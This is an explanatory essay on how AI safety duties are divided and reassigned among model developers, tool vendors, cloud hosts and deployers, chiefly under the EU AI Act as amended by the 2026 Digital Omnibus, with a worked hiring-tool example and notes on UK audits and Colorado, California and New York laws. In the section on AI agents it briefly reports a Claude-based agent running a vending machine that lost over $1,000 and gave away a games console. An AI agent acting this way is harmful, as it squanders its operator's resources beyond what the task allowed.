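# When safety obligations shift between parties in the AI supply chain

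## Who are the parties, and what does it mean to move a safeguard between them?

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that build, host, sell and use an AI system. Few AI products come from a single firm. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third rents out the servers, and a fourth uses the product on people. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a chain of separate organisations that pass data to one another. Each controls its own component, and typically nobody controls the whole.

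Safeguards in AI products are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as a content filter, a test for bias, a log, or a step at which a person must approve a decision. Laws, technical standards and contracts determine who must put each safeguard in place and keep it working. This duty is a safety obligation, and a change in which party holds it is a reassignment. A reassignment can happen when a legislature passes a new law, a vendor rewrites its terms, or a customer alters the product. Many reassignments are sensible, since the party that first held a duty isn't always the one best placed to prevent the harm, but they cause problems when the new party cannot carry out the duty.

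### A hiring tool and the firms behind it

A retailer that gets thousands of job applications might buy a tool to rank them. The seller is a small software firm that has never trained a model. It built the tool on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. A large model developer trained that model. The small firm uses it through a cloud host, which runs the model on its own servers and answers requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

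The European Union's AI Act, which lists hiring among its high-risk uses, has its own names for these roles. Roughly, the small firm is the "provider" of the tool because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The retailer is the "deployer" because it uses the tool under its own authority. The model developer is the provider of the model.

| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
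|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model; some of the traffic | The model, its built-in refusals, its terms of use |
| Cloud host | Accounts and traffic on its service | Access, filters on the service, which model versions stay available |
| Small firm (provider of the tool) | Its own code, instructions and test results | The instructions to the model, the ranking rules, the recruiter's screen |
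| Retailer (deployer) | The vacancies, the applications, who got the job | The settings on offer, whether a person reviews the ranking, whether to use the tool at all |
| Applicant | The outcome, and any notice the retailer gives | Very little, beyond asking for a review or complaining |

No party in the table knows everything relevant to safety. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which labels the parties differently from the Act, makes this point about regulated businesses such as banks. Model developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how anyone will use them. The business using the model knows that use best but may know nothing of the failure modes. The firms in between are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. *Allocating accountability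 in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) raises the same concern that some small British companies selling AI services directly to customers won't have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

### The four parts of an obligation

It is more useful to divide a safety obligation into four parts, even if a statute or contract presents it as one: a duty, technical control, information and a penalty. Suppose the safeguard is a check that the hiring tool does not mark applicants down for their sex or ethnicity. Some party must have a duty to run the check, and some party needs the technical control to act on a bad result by changing the ranking or switching off the tool. Both tasks require information about how the model works and which applicants it rejected. There also has to be a penalty for whoever fails, because otherwise the duty is only advice. Brown's framework is similar. He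 proposes that regulators assign responsibility by looking at transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability.

These parts can move separately. If the small firm's terms make the retailer responsible for bias testing, the retailer also takes on much of the exposure to claims from rejected applicants. Control does not move with the duty, because the retailer can stop using the tool but cannot retrain the model or rewrite the ranking. The information is split between the retailer, which has the hiring outcomes, and the companies further up the supply chain, which know the model.

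A different clause might move only the penalty. The small firm could promise to reimburse the retailer for any damages, while the retailer still has to run the check. A technical standard might move only the control, for instance by placing the approval button in the retailer's own recruitment software, regardless of who is responsible for a bad decision under the statute.

Legislation can produce the same mismatch, as Cobbe and colleagues found in the draft AI Act. A customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended would have become responsible for the underlying system, including requirements on training and testing that the customer had no means of meeting. The firm that built and controlled the technology would have had no obligations. Cobbe and colleagues expected some customers to pretend to comply, which the Act's reliance on self-assessment would have made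 easy. Their criticism concerns the draft and may not apply to what the adopted Act requires of the original provider.

Reed and colleagues adopt the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor's principle that a party can coherently be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, includes a similar condition about control. Recording a firm as owner of the finished system would not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control. Applied strictly, Fraser and Suzor's principle would leave some harms with no responsible party, because sometimes nobody has both knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues don't apply it that strictly. They would keep the regulated business primarily responsible and add duties for firms further up the supply chain according to what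 each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

### Four outcomes of a reassignment

After a reassignment, the duty itself can end up in one of four states:

- Transferred whole: the retailer substantially modifies the tool, and the AI Act now treats the retailer as its provider.
- Divided: the retailer sets out in writing which data the tool may use and why, and the small firm must keep to those instructions.
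- Duplicated: the retailer and the small firm must each monitor the tool for bias.
- Dropped: the small firm leaves the final decision to the retailer's staff, and the staff let the ranking decide.

The divided and duplicated cases follow what the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects of real hiring tools. Parties that duplicate a safeguard still need some contact with each other. According to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026), the employer's share of bias testing includes asking vendors about the vendors' own tests.

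Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited firms that develop or supply such tools. UK data protection law distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the duties, from a "processor", which only follows a controller's instructions. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes several vendors that wrongly classed themselves as processors. Some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who bought the tool, usually under vague contracts that seemed deliberately broad or left the recruiters uninformed. But a vendor that uses its customers' candidate data to develop one central model for all of them is a controller whatever it calls itself, so the legal duty had stayed with the vendor even though it acted as if the duty had moved. The audits were voluntary and left out generative AI, so they don't show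 how common the practice is among tools like the one in the example.

Human review is an example of a dropped safeguard. The law firm Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI* points out that the tools in those audits were meant to support human decisions rather than make them. That design leaves the review to the employer. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* then drew on evidence from more than 30 employers, collected between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers using automated recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. The ICO did not follow individual tools from vendor to employer, so the link between the two findings is an inference. But nobody may do the review if the vendor assumes that the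 employer does it and the employer doesn't realise that the software is deciding. The result would be an enforcement gap, where someone holds a safeguard on paper but nobody carries it out or checks it.

### Technical and legal enforcement

Technical enforcement is software or a procedure that makes a safeguard take effect. The hiring tool might have no option to sort by ethnicity, or it might hold back every rejection until a recruiter has opened the file. Legal enforcement means that an authority, a court or a contract partner makes a party meet its obligation or penalizes it for failing to. This usually happens after the harm, and only if somebody notices.

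Moving a safeguard from one party to another can weaken its technical enforcement without weaken­ing its legal enforcement. Some of the tools the ICO audited had a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A vendor can remove that function, or keep it and have each customer promise not to discriminate. If the vendor relies on the promise, legal enforcement is intact and perhaps a little stronger, since the customer has signed something, but there is no technical enforcement. An applicant who was filtered out would have to discover this before the law could help her.

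Cobbe and colleagues describe the reverse, in which AI service companies keep technical control through their APIs and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will, while their terms disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through its use. A filter at the cloud host may then work well every day, but the small firm has no way to make the host keep it. Such disclaimers aren't always upheld. When deciding who controls personal data, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given the facts more weight than the contract. But a disclaimer is only tested if someone brings a case or a regulator investigates.

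### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see along its supply chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but it may have no way of finding out who is involved beyond that. In the example, the retailer knows the small firm and perhaps the name of the model, but is unlikely to know who labelled the training data. The model developer may see only an account and a stream of requests, with no sign that a retailer is using them to reject people.

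The horizon is a problem for any safeguard that depends on assessing risk, because an assessment needs facts about how one firm built the system and where another uses it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows or controls enough of both to assess risk reliably. Reed and colleagues add reasons why these facts don't reach the party that needs them. Firms withhold them, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Sometimes the firm that created a risk doesn't know it did. And some risks come from the way two components interact, so they don't exist until the final customer switches the product on.

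System prompts, the standing instructions a firm gives a language model before any user's request, are an example. Each firm in the chain can add its own. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each firm can see only what it added, although the combination shapes what the model does. The small firm could write "ignore the applicant's age" and never learn that an instruction further up the chain undercuts it. Failures are also slow to trace. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and replaceable parts that let other industries isolate a failure and correct it.

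Cobbe and colleagues infer the horizon from how firms build and sell these services, but they did not measure how far along the supply chain any given firm can see. They suggest ways to extend it, such as making AI services check who their customers are, as banks do, or monitoring for misuse. They say these measures reach only a step or two.

### How long and how concentrated real chains are

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) provide the best data on actual supply chains in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for documents about 36 large model providers, and used a language model to extract every business relationship it found. After filtering, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. Checkers manually reviewed 50 random entries. They fully confirmed 45, found one error and could not verify the other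 four.

The map is better at showing how many organisations a developer reaches than how long the supply chains are. If we count only cases where one organisation supplies another, OpenAI had 852 organisations within two steps downstream, and Google had 1,019. Cobbe and colleagues think a firm can see about two steps at most, so even a developer that could see that far would be looking at hundreds of organisations. Individual chains can be longer. For example, Google supplies its Gemini 3 model to the data company Snowflake, whose customers build their own applications on it, and those applications have their own users.

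The counts can mislead in two ways. TikTok sits two steps below OpenAI because OpenAI supplies models to ByteDance and ByteDance supplies TikTok, but the model TikTok receives is ByteDance's own video model, so none of OpenAI's safeguards reach TikTok along that path. The map also omits unannounced deals, and small firms' contracts with retailers often go unannounced.

Ties between companies are highly concentrated, with the best-connected tenth of firms holding about 80% of them. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all firms have equal shares and 1 when a single firm has everything, was 0.835 for these ties and 0.873 for ties involving AI models. Concentration dipped during 2023 and has since trended upwards, even as more firms joined. These figures are based on the number of relationships, not the money involved, and a search that starts from 36 big providers will naturally find big providers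 at the centre. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

A party that receives a duty without the means to perform it could, in principle, bargain for the means. The retailer could insist on seeing test results, or on notice before the model changes. The small firm might agree, but it would need the same promises from the developer and the host, and it has little leverage over them. Cobbe and colleagues note that large providers depend only slightly on any one customer and offer at least their smaller clients standard contracts. Concentration can also help, because when a large developer builds a safeguard into its model, hundreds of firms downstream may get it without having to ask, though they may also lose it if the developer removes it.

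## How do AI laws divide duties between those who build and those who deploy?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and gives each firm duties according to its role. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Those include hiring tools, so the small firm that sells the ranking tool and the retailer that uses it would each have its own duties.

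Neither firm has to carry out these duties yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start date of the rules for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were both late.

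Even then, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of an unchanged product count as already on the market. If the small firm starts selling its tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it, neither the firm nor the retailer takes on the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Software firms update their products all the time, so the effect of this exemption depends on which changes count as significant. Switching to a new underlying model might well count.

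### What each side has to do

The provider does most of its work before the sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of Article 9, which requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended, estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, and add whatever it learns from tools already in use. It must then remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and give deployers information and sometimes training. If the tool ranks people lower for career breaks and the small firm could change the ranking, mentioning the problem in the manual isn't enough.

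Articles 10 to 15 add requirements on data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security, and Article 17 requires a quality management system to cover them all. The provider must then show that the tool meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so the small firm would assess its own tool. It takes responsibility for the result by signing the declaration of conformity. After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73).

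The retailer's duties are mostly in Article 26. The table shows how they line up with the provider's.

| Safeguard | Small firm (provider) | Retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Finds and reduces risks throughout the tool's life | Uses the tool according to the instructions |
| Data | Examines training and test data for bias | Keeps input data relevant and representative, if it controls them |
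| Logs | Builds in logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the tool so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent people to do so |
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews experience from all customers | Watches its own use and suspends it if a risk appears |
| Serious incidents | Reports, investigates and corrects | Tells the provider at once, then the authority |
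| Notice to people | Writes the instructions for the retailer | Tells applicants, and any workers affected, about the tool |

Much of this division of duties depends on documents the provider writes. The provider specifies the tool's intended purpose, which determines what risks it has to consider and how it tests the tool. It also writes the instructions the retailer must follow, so it can leave a problem in the design and make handling it the retailer's legal duty. Article 9 limits this by putting design measures before instructions, but somebody would have to check whether a better design was feasible.

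Article 9 also covers only the risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. If the retailer advertises its vacancies where few women will see them, changing the ranking won't fix that, and the risk stays with the retailer. The log duties are similarly limited, since each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If the cloud host holds the only record of the model's output, it's possible that neither the small firm nor the retailer has to keep it.

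Article 27 imposes a separate duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, but only on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants doesn't have to make the assessment. Deployers that must make it may rely on the provider's existing assessment in similar cases. This saves work, but the provider may not know the setting in which the system is used.

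One change in the Omnibus could help deployers find bias. Testing whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for bias testing under strict conditions, and a new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers without obliging them to test. One of the conditions is that no other party may receive the data. If the retailer found that the tool ranks one group lower, it could tell the small firm but could not share the sensitive records that would help the firm find the cause.

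### Human oversight: one side designs it, the other staffs it

Under Article 14, the provider must deliver a system that people can effectively oversee. The retailer's recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret a ranking, override it and stop the tool. She must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, identify measures for the retailer to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the retailer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

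Both firms can meet these duties without anyone catching a bad decision. The small firm's duty covers what the recruiter is able to do, while the retailer's covers who is chosen for the role. Article 26 leaves the retailer free to organise its own staff, so it decides how many files she must review in an hour. One well-trained recruiter facing 3,000 applications a week will probably accept most rankings without questioning them. A regulator could argue that she lacks the "necessary support", but the Act sets no numerical limit on her workload. The ICO found that many British employers probably rely on solely automated decisions, which suggests that the safeguard could realistically fail this way.

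The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule is much easier to check than a general duty to assign suitable staff. It does not apply to policing and border control where it is disproportionate under the law.

Article 4, on "AI literacy", covers staff training. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from companies, but the adopted Omnibus keeps it in a weaker form. Providers and deployers must now take measures to *support* the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission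 and the member states must help them, for instance by publishing practical examples.

The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies, and argued that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for firms whether or not they face sanctions. That is reasonable for firms that already want to train their staff, but it does little to make other firms do so. The problem is worse in the hiring example because the specific duty to assign a competent overseer does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the main provision in the Act that bears on the recruiter's training.

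AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, fit this division less well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries at deployment, a fairly stable level of risk and clearly separate roles. Agents widen the information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers, and duties that rely on the provider disclosing what it knows don't close those gaps. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk rules. The paper opens with the example of an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a vending machine is not a listed high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not apply. The example shows that agents are unreliable, but nobody can tell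 whether the Act's division of duties fails in practice until the high-risk rules start.

### Incident reports: the deployer sees, the provider investigates

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could count as such a breach.

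If the retailer identifies such an incident, it must immediately tell the small firm, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. The small firm must also report to the authority, investigate, assess the risk and correct the tool. It may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the causes of the incident until it has informed the authority. The authority has seven days from the small firm's notification to take appropriate measures. If the retailer can't reach the small firm, the reporting rules apply to the retailer instead.

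This duplication is sensible because the authority should hear from both sides, so that a provider can't block the report by keeping quiet. A provider that finds its system in breach of the Act must also inform deployers, and must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. The retailer has some technical control too, and must suspend use if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk.

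The process is weakest at the start because the retailer's duty to report begins when it has identified an incident. An injury caused by a warehouse robot is easy to notice, but when a ranking tool disadvantages older applicants, each rejection looks ordinary and the pattern shows up only in statistics over many applications. Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" but doesn't expressly require it to compile those statistics, so what the retailer looks for depends largely on what the small firm told it to look for. A provider that doesn't know about a flaw, or prefers not to know, may therefore never hear of it from its customers.

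### Labels for AI-generated content

The transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are the best current example of a binding safeguard divided between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) summarises the split. Providers must design systems such as chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, and must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The duty to disclose AI-written text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

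Software can detect the machine-readable mark, but viewers normally can't see it. The visible disclosure informs viewers, but it depends on the deployer's honesty. If a campaign group uses a commercial video generator to fake a speech by a minister, the generator's provider must mark the file and the group must tell viewers that the speech is fake. If the group doesn't tell them, a platform might still detect the mark, as long as it has survived editing and compression. Article 50 doesn't require deployers to preserve the mark, and it requires providers to make the mark robust only as far as technically feasible.

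People who make deepfakes in their private lives are not deployers under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. The provider's mark is therefore the only labelling that Article 50 requires for their content.

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had a grace period for marking until 2 December 2026, but deployers had none. For those four months, a deployer could be required to make a public disclosure about content from a tool that did not yet mark it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites the law firm Morgan Lewis's advice that deployers ask whether their providers were relying on the grace period. By mid-August, more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code of practice on labelling.

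A new prohibition makes providers more firmly responsible for technical safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system intended to produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if they lack reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training or output filters. The safeguards must prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, so a customer's promise not to misuse the system is unlikely to be enough alone. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system to produce such material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful work therefore does not breach it, though the provider may already have done so.

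### Who enforces the duties

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, will enforce most of the high-risk rules. Other bodies cover some sectors, such as financial supervisors for AI that banks use in their financial services. The most important exception for supply chains is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that also supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus gives it sole responsibility for AI systems when the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model. However, national authorities still oversee such systems in some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and courts. The AI Office also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

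The AI Office's responsibility extends to deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider, so a hiring tool could have two enforcers. If the model developer sells a hiring tool of its own, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the retailer. The AI Office would then check whether the override button works, and the national authority would check whether the retailer has put someone competent in charge of using it. If the small firm built the tool on someone else's model, the national authority supervises both the firm and the retailer.

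Under the Omnibus, a national authority that suspects the provider can ask the AI Office to look into it, but the AI Office has up to four months to answer whether it will act. The provider sends its incident reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That may not be the country where the applicants were rejected, though the retailer must still inform its own authority.

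According to 高, fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets the same ceiling for the main duties of high-risk providers and deployers. For smaller companies the lower figure applies, so a provider with €10 million in turnover would face at most €300,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on firms under its supervision that ignore its orders.

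By March 2026, seven months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their "single point of contact" for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without completing the paperwork, and more have probably reported since. The figure also doesn't measure the authorities' staff or expertise. But the delay was more than clerical, since lawmakers gave the slow creation of national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

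### American choices

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law that imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and required annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The original law never took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026), so it offers no evidence on whether a shared duty of care would have worked.

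Colorado's replacement law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination for both developers and deployers, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. Developers must give deployers technical documentation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Deployers must keep records for three years and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, explain what part the system played. The person can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision.

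Colorado's new law requires the deployer to tell the person, on request, the system's name, version and developer and what personal data it used, but only "to the extent received from the developer", as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* reports. This limit is fair to a deployer that was told nothing, but if the developer doesn't provide the details, the rejected applicant can't get them from the deployer and has no claim against it for leaving them out.

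She couldn't bring such a claim in any case, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that many industries likely to use such systems are exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

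California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

When all the duties fall on the developer, no safeguard can get lost in a handover, and the state knows whom to hold responsible. The developer also controls the model, so the same party has both the duties and the technical control. However, a customer may be the first to see a model misbehave, and neither law requires the customer to tell the developer. Both laws also target catastrophic harm, so they would not help a job applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly ranked last.

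## When does a deployer become the provider, and what does the first provider still owe?

A retailer that buys a hiring tool is at first its deployer but can become its provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. The retailer would then have all the provider duties listed in Article 16, and the small firm that built the tool would no longer be its provider. Like the other high-risk rules for hiring tools, this one starts in December 2027.

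### Three ways to become the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces the current text, with the changes that the Omnibus made in July 2026. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system stays high-risk.
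3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

Rebranding and repurposing don't require any technical change. If the retailer passes the hiring tool on to its franchisees under its own brand, it becomes the provider without changing the code. A company that uses a general-purpose chat system to filter job applicants has likewise changed the system's purpose without changing the software.

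The rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, so the retailer and the small firm can agree that the small firm stays responsible for the rebranded tool. It's less clear whether such an agreement binds the national authority or only the two firms. The other two rules have no such clause, so if the retailer rebuilds the ranking, it becomes the provider even if the small firm has promised in writing to keep the provider's duties. The retailer could still pay the small firm to do the work, but the retailer would answer to the authority. The difference makes some sense, because a modification can make the small firm's tests and documents wrong in a way that a new logo does not.

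If an AI system is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider when the system goes on the market with the product or is put into service later, in either case under the manufacturer's name.

### Which changes to a hiring tool are substantial?

The modification rule depends on whether a change is substantial. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Schnurr (2026) applies this definition to invented cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. A substantially changed system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, though EU guidance on product rules suggests that nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't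 affect.

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, universities and companies. The series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own.

Schnurr's first case is close to the retailer's situation in this example. A vendor has assessed its system for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. The vendor never tested the system on such data, and Schnurr treats promotion as a separate high-risk use. He thinks the changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them.

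Most customers will probably change less than that. Schnurr gives four smaller changes and leaves each of them open.

| Change | Made by | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | The use is still recruitment, but the tool now affects a broader group of people |
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | The data are of the same kind, but performance may shift between demographic groups |
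| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Retailer | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Vendor | Accuracy changes significantly, and the vendor may or may not have planned for it |

A vendor that supplies a settings screen presumably expects customers to use it. If the vendor assessed the tool across the full range of settings, adjusting them isn't a substantial change. If it assessed only the default settings, a recruiter who moves a slider could in principle make her employer the provider. When the vendor replaces the model, it remains the provider and may need a new assessment, but no duty moves to the employer.

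Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment takes more work before the sale, but later changes are then more likely to count as foreseen, which keeps the duties with the vendor. A narrow assessment takes less work but makes it easier for customers to become providers by accident. Customers do get some information, since Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any changes the vendor determined in advance.

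Schnurr also lists changes that future guidance could treat as affecting compliance, including reconfigured filters, new safety thresholds, different arrangements for human oversight, and a shift in who is responsible for monitoring the system after sale. If regulators adopted this list, reassigning one safeguard could itself be a substantial modification. Suppose the small firm's assessment assumed that its own staff would review borderline rejections, and the retailer later takes over that review. The retailer might then take on all of the provider's duties, even though it meant to accept only one.

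Software also changes through many small updates, none of which may be substantial alone. Schnurr would keep routine updates outside the rule so that firms aren't afraid to improve their products. He suggests a possible periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, although this would add to firms' compliance costs. Without a check of this kind, a firm could gradually replace most of a tool and never reassess it. Tools already on the market lose their exemption from the high-risk rules at the same threshold, because recital 177 of the Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

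### What the first provider owes the new one

When a customer becomes the provider, the first provider loses that status only for "that specific AI system", so the small firm would presumably remain the provider of the copies it sold to other retailers. The firm must still cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply, especially for the conformity assessment.

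The 2024 Act already contained this general duty. The Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a list of what it includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

A retailer that has turned the hiring tool into a promotion tool could use all of this. The documentation would show what data the small firm trained the tool on. The known failure modes might include marking people down for career breaks, which would matter just as much for promotions. With test access, the retailer could run its own staff records through the tool before relying on it.

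This partly addresses Cobbe and colleagues' criticism of the draft Act. But the list mostly covers information, and the retailer still couldn't retrain the model if its tests showed that the tool ranks women lower. It could ask for retraining as "other assistance", but it's uncertain whether an authority would consider that reasonable.

The list has other limits. The small firm has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, so a firm that never tested for age bias has nothing to disclose about it. Article 25 also leaves trade secret protection in place, so the first provider has grounds to withhold some documents.

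The first provider may not know that it owes anything. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification, and it's unclear whether original providers must look for modifications themselves. The first provider could learn of the change from the EU's public database of high-risk systems if the new provider registers there, but a retailer that doesn't realise it has become the provider won't register. It will keep relying on the small firm for duties that the small firm no longer legally has, which would create an enforcement gap that neither firm intended.

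### When the first provider has ruled out high-risk use

Article 25(2) makes an exception for a first provider that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The small firm can't use this exception because its hiring tool is already high-risk. The exception suits sellers of general-purpose products, such as a chat assistant that a customer might turn into a hiring tool.

The exception is oddly drafted because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its status. Under a literal reading, a seller that prohibited hiring uses would remain a provider of the system alongside the customer that ignored the prohibition, while a seller that prohibited nothing would no longer be one. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted this result.

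The exception is better read as removing only the seller's duty to help, so the seller still stops being the provider. It ends by stating that the seller "therefore" has no obligation to cooperate or hand over documentation. The 2024 version mentioned only the documentation, and the Omnibus added cooperation. Recital 86 of the Act also links the exclusion to cooperation and assumes the loss of provider status. Schnurr likewise describes the exception as a waiver of the cooperation duties. But when lawmakers rewrote the paragraph in 2026, they kept the phrase "This paragraph shall not apply", which would give an authority a textual argument for pursuing the seller.

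On that reading, the customer has all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to meet them. That's reasonable for the seller, since a customer that ignores an express prohibition has little claim to its help. But the job applicants had no part in this, and the firm assessing the tool that ranks them may know very little about the model inside it.

A sentence in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses may not be enough to get this protection. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including usage policies and sales material. If those materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Under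 paragraph 12, stating an exclusion doesn't help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded uses.

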